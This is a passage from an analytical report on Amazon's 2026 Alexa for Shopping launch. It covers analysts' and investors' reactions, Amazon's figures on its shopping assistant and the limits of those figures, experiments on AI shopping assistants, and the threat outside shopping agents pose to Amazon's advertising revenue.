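A brand that sells through ChatGPT to avoid depending on Amazon could end up depending on OpenAI. Merchants that had built a connection for Instant Checkout, for example, had to adopt a different arrangement within months. The change did little harm to Etsy, whose spokesperson said it would not require a major shift in strategy. A similar change would do much more harm to a shop that got half its orders through ChatGPT.

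OpenAI also decides which products people see. At launch, it said that it did not give Instant Checkout items preference in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, it considered whether they offered Instant Checkout when ranking them, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was meant to improve the user's experience, which is reasonable, but it also gave merchants a reason to adopt the checkout. OpenAI can also remove products or ban sellers that break its rules.

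Small merchants have less say than Walmart over sales through outside agents. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reports that Shopify emailed merchants in March 2026 to say it would switch on sales through ChatGPT by default and that they could change the setting. Amazon's Buy for Me also included merchants unless they objected. Shopify's version is easier to defend because Shopify told its merchants beforehand, gave them a switch in software they already used, and sent customers to the merchants' own stores to pay. But an owner who missed the email would still have joined without deciding to.

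## How analysts and investors read the launch

*Bank of America resets Amazon stock forecast after Alexa for Shopping launch* (Miami Herald, 2026) presents the assistant as Amazon's response to AI shopping tools from OpenAI, Google and Walmart, which some investors saw as a threat to Amazon's store. Analysts who commented in May 2026 mostly liked the assistant. Amazon's shares fell in the week after the launch, but the price moves too much for other reasons for anyone to attribute that fall, or any other move that spring, to the launch.

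### What analysts said in May 2026

Justin Post, who covers Amazon for Bank of America, made the most detailed case for the launch. He expects the assistant to improve as more people use it. As it learns more about them, it should recommend things they are more likely to buy, which would bring them back. Amazon credits Rufus with adding nearly $12 billion a year in sales by late 2025. Post's team thought Alexa for Shopping could add nearly $215 billion in sales and $20 billion in retail profit by 2035.

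The Miami Herald's summary doesn't make clear whether the $215 billion is for 2035 alone or for the whole decade. The added sales would have to grow by about a third every year for ten years to reach that figure in 2035, but only by about 10% a year to reach it as a ten-year total.

Post kept his target price for the shares, usually a one-year forecast, at $310. His note listed three risks to Amazon: competition from physical and local shops, the loss of cloud customers to rivals with better AI, and the cost of investing in AWS. It did not list outside shopping agents. Post's team had studied web traffic data from the research firm Similarweb and concluded that the threat from such agents had not materialised. That conclusion was reasonable in May, when OpenAI had recently dropped Instant Checkout and Muse was still four months away.

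Of the 46 analysts who covered Amazon at the time, 45 recommended buying the shares and one recommended holding them, so a favourable rating is weak evidence of what an analyst thought of this launch.

Retail analysts paid more attention to the product. Juozas Kaziukėnas called the launch "a graduation party for Rufus", since Amazon had dropped both the Rufus name and the beta label. He also told Modern Retail that the launch gave Alexa a second chance to become a real shopping assistant, after years in which few people bought things by voice. Modern Retail was less enthusiastic, and noted that the new assistant looked very similar to Rufus and mostly packaged features Amazon had already been testing or releasing.

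In *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus under new ‘Alexa for Shopping’ brand*, the research firm EMARKETER interpreted the merger as Amazon creating a single layer for finding and buying products across all its devices.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that Amazon was catching up with its rivals. Walmart launched Sparky in June 2025, 16 months after Amazon launched Rufus. The Miami Herald lists Instant Checkout among the rival products, but OpenAI had abandoned it two months before Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping. Amazon was behind in one respect, because people could already ask ChatGPT a shopping question without first finding a special icon.

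Amazon had more at stake in the search bar than in any other part of the launch. Bloomberg described it as some of the most valuable real estate in retail. If people get used to asking an outside chatbot which pushchair to buy, they may search Amazon only for the one it recommends, or shop elsewhere. An AI answer in the search bar gives them less reason to start with the chatbot. But Modern Retail pointed out that most of Amazon's advertising income comes from sponsored listings in ordinary search results, so Amazon was changing the page where it makes most of that money. Jassy has said that AI conversations will offer new places for adverts.

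In *AMZN Deepens Its AI-Powered Shopping Push* (2026), the investment research firm Zacks saw the launch as part of Amazon's attempt to dominate conversational shopping while its spending on AI used up nearly all its spare cash.

### The share price around 13 May

Amazon's shares closed at about $270 on launch day, according to StatMuse (2026). Technology shares generally did well that day. AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 5/13/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 0.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite rose 1.2%. Both reached records, even though most US shares fell.

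| Date in 2026 | Amazon's share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | About $260 | Amazon published first-quarter results after the market closed |
| 4 May | $272.11 | |
| 13 May | About $270 | Alexa for Shopping launched |
| 14 May | $267.21 | |
| 15 May | $264.15 | |
| 19 May | About $259 | |
| 22 May | $266.32 | News coverage of Bank of America's note |

Amazon's share price was high on 13 May, the day of the launch, but it had been about $2 higher nine days earlier. It fell 1.1% on each of the two days after the launch, and by 19 May it was 4% lower than on launch day. Zacks' *Why Is Amazon (AMZN) Up 3.4% Since Last Earnings Report?* (2026) found in late May that the shares had gained less than the S&P 500 in the month or so since the results. If investors had thought the new assistant made Amazon much more valuable, the shares should have risen more than the market and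 stayed up.

MarketBeat's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026) shows that Amazon's shares had still gained 15.4% for the year by 22 May, which means they began the year at about $231. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had risen by about 9%. But most of Amazon's gain came before 29 April, two weeks before anyone could use Alexa for Shopping.

### First-quarter results, cloud growth and AI spending

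Amazon's results of 29 April gave investors plenty of other reasons to buy or sell. Amazon (2026) reported that sales grew 17% from a year earlier, to $181.5 billion. AWS, its cloud business, grew 28%, its fastest rate in 15 quarters. AWS brought in only about a fifth of sales but 59% of operating profit, so investors had good reason to watch it more closely than the store.

Net income rose even faster, to $30.3 billion from $17.1 billion. That increase overstates Amazon's improvement, because the total includes a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic.

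At least six firms raised their price targets for Amazon after its earnings report, two weeks before the May launch, so the launch did not prompt the increases. JPMorgan and Canaccord raised theirs to $330, and Piper Sandler went from $260 to $315, according to Star-Telegram's *JPMorgan raises Amazon stock price target after earnings* (2026). UBS and Susquehanna also raised theirs, and MarketBeat reports that Morgan Stanley went from $300 to $330.

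Investors also had reason to worry about Amazon's spending. The company had said it would spend about $200 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, including AI, chips, robots and satellites. Its twelve-month free cash flow, the cash left after it pays for things such as buildings and equipment, fell to $1.2 billion from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that after the results, the shares slid nearly 2% in after-hours trading and then rose about 3%.

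Someone who bought Amazon shares in early May was therefore betting mainly that $200 billion of spending would pay off through AWS. The share price could rise or fall a long way depending on that outcome, even if customers didn't change how they shopped.

### What one assistant is worth to a $2.9 trillion company

Amazon's quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 10.76 billion shares. At $270 each, the company was worth about $2.9 trillion, and a 1% move in the share price changed that by $29 billion.

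Amazon credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion a year in added sales. At a profit margin of 5 to 10%, that would add $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in profit. The margin is an assumption, but a fairly safe one, because Amazon's North American business outside the cloud had an operating margin of 8% in the first quarter, and Post's forecast for 2035 implies about 9%.

At its first-quarter pace, Amazon was making about $96 billion in operating profit a year, so Rufus would account for roughly 1% of it. If investors valued Rufus's profit like the rest of Amazon's, it would be worth between $18 billion and $36 billion, or $1.70 to $3.40 a share. The shares fell by about $3 on 14 May. Investors had known about the $12 billion since February, so the launch should have moved the price only if it changed what they expected Rufus's successor to add.

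Even if investors fully believed Post's forecast, its effect on Amazon's share price would be hard to detect. If the forecast means $20 billion of extra profit in 2035, and investors then pay 15 times that profit, it would add $300 billion to Amazon's value that year. Discounted at 10% a year, that would be worth about $127 billion in 2026, or a little over 4% of Amazon's value. Amazon's shares lost nearly that much between 13 and 19 May.

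Bank of America's method shows why the cloud matters more to Amazon's value than Rufus does. The bank adds up the values of Amazon's parts, each calculated as a multiple of expected 2027 sales. The multiple is nine for AWS, five for advertising and one for goods that Amazon sells itself. On first-quarter figures, AWS would be worth about $1.35 trillion, nearly half of the whole company. If AWS sales were 1% higher, Amazon's value would rise by about $13.5 billion, more than the $12 billion that all of Rufus's added sales would contribute even if Amazon had sold every item itself.

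The same method helps explain why outside agents worry investors. Herrera reports that Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year. If agents cost Amazon a tenth of that revenue, its value would fall by about $34 billion on Bank of America's multiples, nearly three times the value Rufus's sales add.

Three weeks after the launch, the analyst Suzy Davidkhanian asked, "Is Amazon even a retailer anymore?" She listed Amazon's moves from books into a marketplace, cloud computing, delivery services, advertising and AI chips. EMARKETER's *Amazon's AI and infrastructure ambitions raise questions about its retail future* (2026), which quotes her, adds that the store still fuels growth in all the other divisions. If that is right, a good shopping assistant may be worth more to Amazon than the sales it generates, because shoppers who stay with Amazon also see its adverts and keep paying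 for Prime.

### How analysts read Muse

Investors reacted much more clearly to Muse than they had to Alexa for Shopping. Meta's shares rose 6.6% on 9 September, the day after the release, as analysts praised the agent's potential. The next day Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan upgraded Meta from neutral to overweight, meaning he expected the shares to outperform others he covers. Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Upgraded at JPMorgan as Muse Highlights Better AI Position* (2026) reports that he cited Muse's rise to third place in the US app store on its second day and Meta's ability to offer it to about 4 billion existing users.

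The comparison with Amazon isn't quite fair. Muse was a new kind of product for Meta, whereas Amazon had replaced one shopping assistant with a better one. Meta's shares had also barely changed over the year, and many investors doubted its position in AI. The shares had been recovering since August, partly because Meta had settled some lawsuits over social media. Still, the 6.6% rise came the day after Muse's release and coincided with analysts' comments about it. Amazon's shares had no similar rise in May.

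JPMorgan later wrote that tens of millions of businesses could eventually use Muse. It had also been optimistic about Amazon in the spring. The two views are compatible because Amazon could lose some advertising to Muse and still be a good investment if AWS keeps growing.

Post's view of outside agents became more cautious. In a late October research note, he presented Muse as a test for Amazon, according to an Axios report that Constantin cites. Five months earlier, his team had seen no sign of the threat in its traffic data. By October, millions of people had set up Muse and Amazon had blocked it.

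### Forecasts of agent-led shopping

Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that shopping agents would account for between $190 billion and $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10 to 20% of the market. The bank must therefore have assumed a total of about $1.9 trillion. To reach that total, the market would have to grow roughly 9% a year from its mid-2026 level of about $1.36 trillion a year.

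Agents' assumed share of the market is much less certain than the market's assumed size. Bain put agents' share of the value of worldwide online purchases at 0.2% in November 2026. For even Morgan Stanley's lower forecast to come true, that share would have to grow to fifty times its size in about four years. Morgan Stanley also made its forecast before Instant Checkout failed and Muse appeared, so it had little real behaviour to base it on.

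Other forecasts are much higher, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190–385 billion by 2030 | US online spending through agents |
| McKinsey | $900 billion–$1 trillion by 2030 | US retail revenue that agents "orchestrate" |
| Meta | $3–5 trillion by 2030 | Worldwide "economic impact" of agentic commerce |
| Bank of America | Nearly $215 billion by 2035 | Added sales from Alexa for Shopping alone |

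The highest figure comes from a July 2026 report that promotes AI agents to businesses (Meta, 2026). Meta offers its own business agent, so it benefits if shop owners believe the number. "Economic impact" is also vague enough to include a purchase in which an agent only answered one question.

None of the first three forecasts includes an estimate of how much Amazon would gain or lose. Most of the spending would probably have happened anyway, and the effect on Amazon depends on whose agent handles it. An investor who accepts Morgan Stanley's highest figure could reasonably be optimistic or pessimistic about Amazon's shares.

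### The autumn results

Amazon's shares rose further in the summer. On 3 August they gained 4.6% and traded as high as $287.20. Edgeman (2026), in *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Shares Up 4.6% on Analyst Upgrade*, links the rise to Bank of America raising its price target from $310 to $320. The gain was worth more than $130 billion, which is large for a $10 change in one bank's target. Second-quarter results, in which AWS grew 37%, may have contributed more.

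By late October, investors were worrying about the cost of AI across the technology industry. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply on 29 October after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and heavy spending on property and equipment. Amazon published its third-quarter results that afternoon. According to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), Amazon had already raised its planned capital spending for the year to $220 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. It spent $128 billion in 2025.

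Amazon's shares fell nearly 7% in after-hours trading. Revenue and earnings per share were slightly below analysts' forecasts, and advertising grew more slowly than they expected. AWS grew 39.3%, which beat the published forecasts, but Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies said large investors had wanted more than 40%. He called the results "mostly weak". His colleague Jeffrey Favuzza saw Amazon's prediction that AWS would grow 40% a year in 2027 and 2028 as a positive sign.

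Jassy told investors that outside shopping agents had not caused the weak advertising growth, according to Herrera (2026) in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. But Emily Collins, a research director at Forrester, wrote that how far such agents would disrupt product discovery and advertising "remains an open question for all of Big Tech", in a note quoted in MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026).

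Amazon also reported that customers' interactions with Alexa for Shopping had grown 570% in a year, but its shares still fell. A 7% drop from the May valuation would amount to about $200 billion, many times any reasonable estimate of what Amazon was earning from the assistant.

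## Whether the assistant adds sales and whether shoppers want agents

The 570% rise in interactions shows that customers are using Amazon's assistant far more than they did a year earlier, but not whether they buy more as a result. Amazon has given investors one estimate of added sales and two comparisons between customers who use the assistant and customers who don't. The comparisons could show much the same differences even if the assistant didn't lead customers to buy more.

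### What Amazon's figures measure

| Announced | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 250 million users | Customers who had used Rufus so far that year |
| 30 October 2025 | 60% more likely to complete a purchase | Shoppers using Rufus against shoppers not using it |
| 5 February 2026 | 300 million users | Customers who used Rufus in 2025 |
| 5 February 2026 | Nearly $12 billion | "Incremental annualized sales" in 2025 |
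| 29 October 2026 | 400 million users | Customers who used the assistant in twelve months, under either name |
| 29 October 2026 | Interactions up 570% | Use of the assistant against a year earlier |
| 29 October 2026 | 50% more spent per order | US customers using the assistant against those who don't |

The 60% figure comes from Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025. Jassy repeated it on the February call, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) applies it to customers who use Rufus during a shopping trip, so Amazon may be comparing trips rather than people. Someone who asks whether a particular blender crushes ice is probably closer to buying a blender than the same person scrolling through kitchen gadgets on another day.

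The estimate of added sales is a stronger claim, because "incremental" means the sales would not have happened without Rufus. Jassy predicted more than $10 billion in October 2025, and Amazon (2026) raised the figure to nearly $12 billion in February. "Annualised" normally means that a company has scaled up sales from a shorter period to a yearly rate, so Rufus may have added less than $12 billion in 2025. The estimate is a believable size, at about $40 per user and about 2% of Amazon's 2025 sales outside AWS.

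Amazon has disclosed only part of its method. Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* that the company uses an internal measure called "downstream impact", which counts purchases in the seven days after a customer uses Rufus. ChannelX adds that Amazon credits Rufus with a sale if the customer started with Rufus. A seven-day window makes sense because few people buy something like a pushchair as soon as they have read about it. But a customer who asks Rufus about toasters on Monday and buys one on Thursday might have bought one anyway. To call that sale incremental, Amazon has to estimate what the customer would have bought without Rufus, and it has not explained how it does this. PPC Land also notes that the figure depends on assumptions about customers' behaviour.

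Amazon has a method for this kind of problem. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company estimates the effects of hundreds of different actions by hundreds of millions of customers. Software uses each customer's records to predict how likely they were to take an action and how much they would spend. It then checks whether customers who took the action more often than predicted also spent more than predicted. This adjusts for differences that Amazon can see, such as past spending, but not for reasons to buy that are missing from its records, such as a toaster that broke that morning. Amazon has not said whether it used this method for Rufus.

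Amazon planned for a fairly modest profit from Rufus. Smith cites an April 2025 Business Insider report on internal documents that projected over $700 million in operating profit from Rufus that year and $1.2 billion by 2027. The projections included income from adverts in Rufus's answers, so part of the profit did not depend on customers buying more.

### Who counts as a user

Most people who clicked the old Rufus icon had chosen to use the assistant, but someone who types a question into the search bar may not have. Amazon has not said what it counts as an interaction, or whether it counts customers who see an AI overview above ordinary search results as users.

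The search bar probably explains some of the 570% rise, but growth was already fast. Modern Retail reports that in April 2026, a month before the launch, Amazon said engagement with Rufus had risen 400% in a year and monthly users 115%. The number of yearly users grew much more slowly, by about a third from 2025 to the twelve months ending in October 2026. So most of the rise in interactions probably comes from more use per person, unless Amazon has started counting more things as interactions.

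On the October call, Jassy instead compared order sizes, saying that US customers who used the assistant "are spending 50% more per order than those who don't", according to Digital Commerce 360. People have more reason to ask about a $600 television than a $6 pack of sponges, so orders from people who use the assistant would tend to be larger even if its answers didn't affect what they bought. The assistant could also make orders larger, for example by turning a photograph of a handwritten list into a full cart. Amazon has not said whether it compared similar customers or similar products.

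Amazon's total sales provide a rough check. Amazon (2026) reports sales of $156 billion outside AWS in the third quarter of 2026, up 6% from a year earlier. Prime Day had moved out of the quarter in most large countries, and allowing for that, growth was about 11%, much the same as in 2025. If the assistant were making people spend 50% more per order, and they were using it nearly seven times as much, the store's growth should have sped up noticeably, unless the assistant was involved in only a small share of orders. An effect of 2% would be much harder to see in the totals, so this check isn't evidence against the $12 billion.

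### How a 60% gap can arise with no effect

Suppose a store has 5,000 shoppers. Keen shoppers buy 20% of the time and casual ones 4%, whether or not they use the assistant. Keen shoppers are more likely to try it, so they make up 75% of users and 37.5% of non-users.

| | Keen | Casual | Buyers | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | 750 | 250 | 150 + 10 = 160 | 16% |
| 4,000 non-users | 1,500 | 2,500 | 300 + 100 = 400 | 10% |

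Users are 60% more likely to buy (16 versus 10), but everyone bought exactly what they would have bought without the assistant.

Now suppose the store puts the assistant in its search bar, and 1,000 typical non-users start using it without really meaning to. The 2,000 users now include 1,125 keen shoppers and 875 casual ones, and 260 of them buy, or 13%. Non-users still buy 10% of the time. Users are now 30% more likely to buy than non-users, down from 60%, though the assistant is no better or worse. For the same reason, a change in Amazon's 60% figure after May 2026 would be hard to interpret.

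People who use shopping assistants differ from other customers. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 million people who logged in to Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, during two weeks in July 2025. About 6.1% had tried its AI assistant, Wendao. They averaged 797 minutes on the platform and 150 searches, compared with 355 minutes and 67 searches for everyone else. In Ctrip's top loyalty tier, 12.8% had tried Wendao, compared with 4.7% of Silver members.

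Heavy users also see the assistant's icon more often, so they may not be any more eager to use it than lighter users. Some of their extra activity could come from using Wendao, since many had tried it before the study began. But a chatbot is unlikely to have doubled the time people spent on the platform.

The customer's intentions also matter a lot. When people chatted with Wendao but didn't search for a hotel, 18% of their shopping journeys led to an order, compared with 43% when they went back and forth between chat and search. The assistant was the same in both cases, but the typical journey that combined chat and search lasted four days and included 150 hotel searches, which suggests that those customers were determined to travel.

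### What a randomised test would add

In a randomised test, the imaginary store would give the assistant to a random half of its shoppers, so about 45% of each half would be keen. If the assistant had no effect on sales, both halves would buy about 11.2% of the time. If the half with the assistant bought clearly more, the store could attribute the difference to the assistant.

The store would have to compare everyone who could use the assistant with everyone who couldn't, including people who ignored it. Including those people makes a real effect look smaller. If a fifth of shoppers used the assistant and it raised their chance of buying from 16% to 17%, the share of all shoppers who buy would rise only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 400,000 shoppers in each group. Amazon easily has enough shoppers for such a test, but most stores don't.

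A good test would also run for several months and count returns. A price alert may persuade someone to buy detergent in June instead of July, which would look like an extra sale in a shorter test. Amazon may well have run such tests, but it has not published one for Rufus or Alexa for Shopping.

### Experiments in live stores

Other companies have let researchers publish experiments of this kind. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven experiments that a large international marketplace ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the marketplace and two consulted for it.

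The most relevant experiment involved 44,614 customers who asked for help before buying. About two-thirds of them got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. Customers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 28%.

The message may have annoyed some people enough to leave, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. Customers who got AI help with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only human help, though that result is statistically weak. The AI alone did about as well as human staff.

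The chatbot raised the share of customers who bought something from about 6% to 7.3%, an increase of 21.7%. That is a large effect, but only about a third of Amazon's 60% gap, even though the customers without the chatbot got no help. An Amazon customer who doesn't use the assistant can still read hundreds of reviews. Most of Amazon's gap therefore probably comes from who uses the assistant and when.

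Among people who bought, those with the chatbot spent slightly less on average, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 3%. This is evidence against attributing Amazon's 50% figure to its assistant, but the comparison is limited because the marketplace's chatbot only answered questions, while Alexa for Shopping can also fill a cart.

Some of the marketplace's other AI tools reached far more customers but had smaller effects. Using AI to interpret searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish raised sales by 2.9%, and adding AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. AI-written titles for Google adverts had no detectable benefit.

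New and less active customers gained the most from the marketplace's AI. But at Ctrip, the most active customers were the most likely to try the assistant. If both patterns hold at Amazon, the old Rufus icon mainly attracted people who needed little help. Moving the assistant into the search bar could then add more sales while shrinking the gap between users and non-users that Amazon cites.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant for livestream shopping, where a presenter shows products to an audience too large to answer individually, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*. The experiment took place at Alibaba, according to the University of Miami (2025). Giving viewers the assistant raised sales by 3.00% and cut the return rate by 12.55%. In a separate online experiment, people found the assistant both informative and distracting, but the information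 mattered more than the distraction.

The fall in returns may have been worth more than the extra sales. If viewers normally returned 30% of what they bought, the two effects together would raise the value of the goods they kept by about 8.5%. Amazon has published no return rates for its assistant's users, so its figures could omit a similar benefit, or a loss if the assistant leads people to buy things they later return. The researchers submitted their paper in February 2023, a year before Rufus appeared, so the assistant they tested was probably much less capable than current ones.

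Amazon's $12 billion figure looks more believable than its 60% or 50% figures when compared with these experiments. If Rufus users accounted for half of the store's sales, Rufus would have needed to raise their spending by about 4% to add $12 billion. That is slightly more than the effect of better search at the marketplace and far less than the effect of the marketplace's chatbot.

### Asking AI what to buy

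Amazon's 400 million users show that people will try an assistant in a store where they already shop. Jassy claims that few customers yet shop through outside agents, and he seems to mean researching products as well as ordering them, judging by the remarks Constantin quotes.

Surveys suggest that many people now ask AI for help with shopping. Herrera cites a November 2026 survey by the National Retail Federation, a trade association, in which roughly half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI to help them buy things. That could mean asking ChatGPT for gift ideas or using Amazon's own assistant. In an earlier Adobe survey, which Yan and colleagues mention, 38% of US consumers had used generative AI for online shopping.

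By contrast, Bain found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of traffic to retailers' websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked households' browsing and found that people followed a link to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over ten months, about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT were never recorded following a link from it.

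But people can take a chatbot's advice without clicking its link. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. Its main results cover people who had not visited the retailer in the previous week. When an assistant named one of the retailer's products, they viewed that product's page within a day 2.07% of the time, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks.

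These people might have been looking at popular products, so the researchers also compared each person's visits with a similar answer that someone else received. On days when people opened a product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer and 1.5% saw one from the other person's.

After an assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to the store showed no sign of the assistant's link. More than half followed a web search. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a quiet blender and then searches for the model by name looks to the store like any other search customer. At Amazon, the same person might then ask Alexa for Shopping whether the jug is dishwasher-safe. Amazon could then credit Alexa with a sale that began in ChatGPT under the seven-day rule.

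Many of those visits would have happened anyway, so the extra visits better measure AI's influence. About four in five of the extra visits showed no sign of the link. If that holds generally, AI could be prompting up to five times the share of retailers' traffic recorded in referral data, which would still be less than 5% based on Bain's figure. Counts of AI traffic on Black Friday and Cyber Monday also miss such visits if they rely on links. The undercount may be larger for Amazon than for most stores, because people who had visited a store in the past week were less than half as likely to arrive through the link as those who hadn't.

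The study's two researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor with an interest in showing that chatbots influence shoppers, and they did not disclose the size of their panel. They measured visits, not purchases. Only 2 of every 100 answers that named a product led to a visit to its page within a day.

People who did visit after a recommendation viewed at least two products on 31.4% of those visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. Many shoppers seem to want a suggestion from AI and then to make up their own minds.

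### Letting AI pay

Far fewer people let an agent complete the purchase. Bain estimated that agents completed 0.4% of online transactions worldwide in November, while half of holiday shoppers in a survey planned to use AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Bain counts transactions and the survey counts people. Someone who asks ChatGPT about one present and then buys twenty without its help counts as an AI user in the survey but adds nothing to Bain's total.

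Jassy is therefore right about purchases. Even the roughly 2.5 million people who had shopped with Muse by October are few compared with Amazon's customers. His claim about research is weaker, at least if research includes asking an outside chatbot for advice.

Walmart's poor results with Instant Checkout fit his explanation that outside agents are not good enough yet. But Muse was still new when he spoke and could not shop at Amazon. Stores may also be undercounting agents' purchases, because an agent that does not identify itself can look like an ordinary customer. Low use so far is therefore weak evidence that people don't want agents.

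People may prefer to pay for things themselves even when an agent works well. Users of Ctrip's assistant, Wendao, can go straight from a conversation to products on the platform, but they mostly use it to explore. The largest share of their requests, 42%, were about tourist attractions. The typical chat took place a little under halfway through a shopping journey, and the typical order came near the end.

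Amazon has better evidence than anyone on whether shoppers want agents, because it doesn't block its own assistant from buying in its store. It knows how many customers have set up an automatic purchase, how many of those orders they cancel within the 24-hour window, and how many customers set up another one. It has not published these numbers.

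## What shopping agents do to Amazon's advertising

Amazon can profit from Alexa for Shopping even if the assistant adds no sales, because a customer who asks it about kettles is still in Amazon's store, where Amazon can show adverts. If the customer sends an outside agent to buy the kettle instead, they may never see the store.

### How a sponsored listing earns money

A kettle maker that wants to appear near the top of Amazon's search results tells Amazon the most it will pay each time a shopper clicks on its listing. When someone searches for "kettle", Amazon's software weighs each seller's bid and how well its product fits the search, then places the winners among the ordinary results with a "Sponsored" label. The seller pays for each click whether or not the shopper buys.

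Suppose 1,000 people see the listing, ten click on it at $1 per click to the seller, and one buys the kettle for $50. Amazon earns $10 from the adverts on top of its commission, and the seller spends a fifth of the kettle's price on advertising. If two of the ten had bought it, each click would have been worth twice as much to the seller, who could have afforded to bid more. Amazon's income from the listing therefore depends on how many people click and how often they then buy.

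### Where an outside agent breaks the chain

An agent that operates ordinary web pages loads the same search results as a person, including the sponsored listings. A person shopping for a kettle tends to start at the top and may stop at the first one that looks good enough, but an agent can compare every result with what the customer asked for, so a place at the top is worth much less. If the agent opens only an unsponsored listing and buys that kettle, Amazon gets its commission but no advertising income.

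When an agent uses a connection provided by the store, there may be no results page, and the shopper sees an advert only if the store includes one and the agent passes it on.

Agents are also harder to persuade. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, calls them "more consistent and rational than we humans are" in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). A banner advert may tempt someone shopping for a kettle to buy a matching toaster too, but an agent will probably buy only the kettle. In experiments with simulated stores, some models even penalised products for being labelled as sponsored.

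Stores can lose information as well as clicks when customers use shopping agents. *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026), an article on the Russian marketing site Sostav, points out that stores would lose some of the customer data they use to target adverts.

### Clicks with nobody looking

An agent may click on sponsored listings simply because it opens many product pages. Suppose an agent opens eight sponsored kettles each time a customer asks for one, but buys one of them only a fifth of the time because it usually finds a better deal elsewhere. The sellers then pay for 40 clicks per sale. At $1 a click, they spend $40 on ads to sell a $50 kettle, four times what they spent when people did the clicking.

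Sellers would respond by bidding less. If they could not tell agents' clicks from people's, they would have to bid less for both, and Amazon would earn less from people's clicks too. Amazon could avoid this by not charging for agents' clicks, or by selling them separately at a lower price, but only if it could identify them. Amazon therefore has a good commercial reason to want agents to identify themselves, which it says Muse does not do while browsing.

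The problem could grow faster than agents' purchases, because an agent may open dozens of pages for every product it buys. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that the cybersecurity company Cheq recorded a hundredfold surge in agent traffic. But Cheq's business includes verifying shopping agents, so it gains when stores worry about them, and traffic that starts near zero can easily grow a hundredfold.

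An agent's click can be valuable to the seller, since the agent may be about to spend the customer's money. But the seller gains from the advert only if it changes what the agent buys. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, told Marketplace that advertising to agents might become more like an auction, in which brands bid to be included or offer the lowest price to win the sale.

Those two kinds of bidding would affect Amazon very differently. If the kettle maker pays to be included in the list an agent considers, Amazon can still collect the money. If the kettle maker competes on price, it might stop spending $10 per sale on adverts and cut its price from $50 to $42. The customer would save $8, the seller would keep $2, and Amazon would lose the $10 and a little commission.

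### How much revenue is at stake

Herrera's $68.6 billion figure for Amazon's advertising business is its 2025 revenue, nearly a tenth of the company's total. Amazon (2026) put it at over $70 billion for the twelve months to March, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, adds up the four quarters to September 2026 to get $78.0 billion.

Amazon depends on advertising more than advertising's one-tenth share of revenue suggests, because selling adverts is much more profitable than selling goods. Amazon does not publish its advertising profit, but its results allow a rough comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, it made $10.3 billion in operating profit outside AWS and $19.6 billion in advertising revenue. If it kept more than about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, then the rest of its business outside AWS, including the shop, lost money as a whole.

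Walmart faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. Sunil (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses*, cites a projection that the two companies together take 88% of US spending on retail media (adverts on retailers' own sites and apps). That is about $65 billion of an estimated $74.4 billion.

Walmart's finance chief said in August that advertising, memberships and its marketplace together produced 45% of the growth in its quarterly operating profit. Walmart still opened its site to agents two months later, so advertising income doesn't by itself force a retailer to shut agents out. By default, Walmart's customers must approve what an agent buys, but they do this after the agent has gone through the search results, where most of the adverts would be.

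### Why advertising growth slowed in the third quarter

Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, to $19.64 billion (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). This was below analysts' forecasts and the slowest growth in nearly four years. It came just after Muse appeared, so investors asked whether agents were to blame, and Jassy said they were not.

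Amazon mainly blames Prime Day's move from the third quarter to the second. Sellers advertise heavily during this summer sale, so revenue shifted with it. Adding the two quarters together removes most of this effect, because each year's total then includes a Prime Day.

| Advertising revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $15.69 billion | $19.81 billion | 26% |
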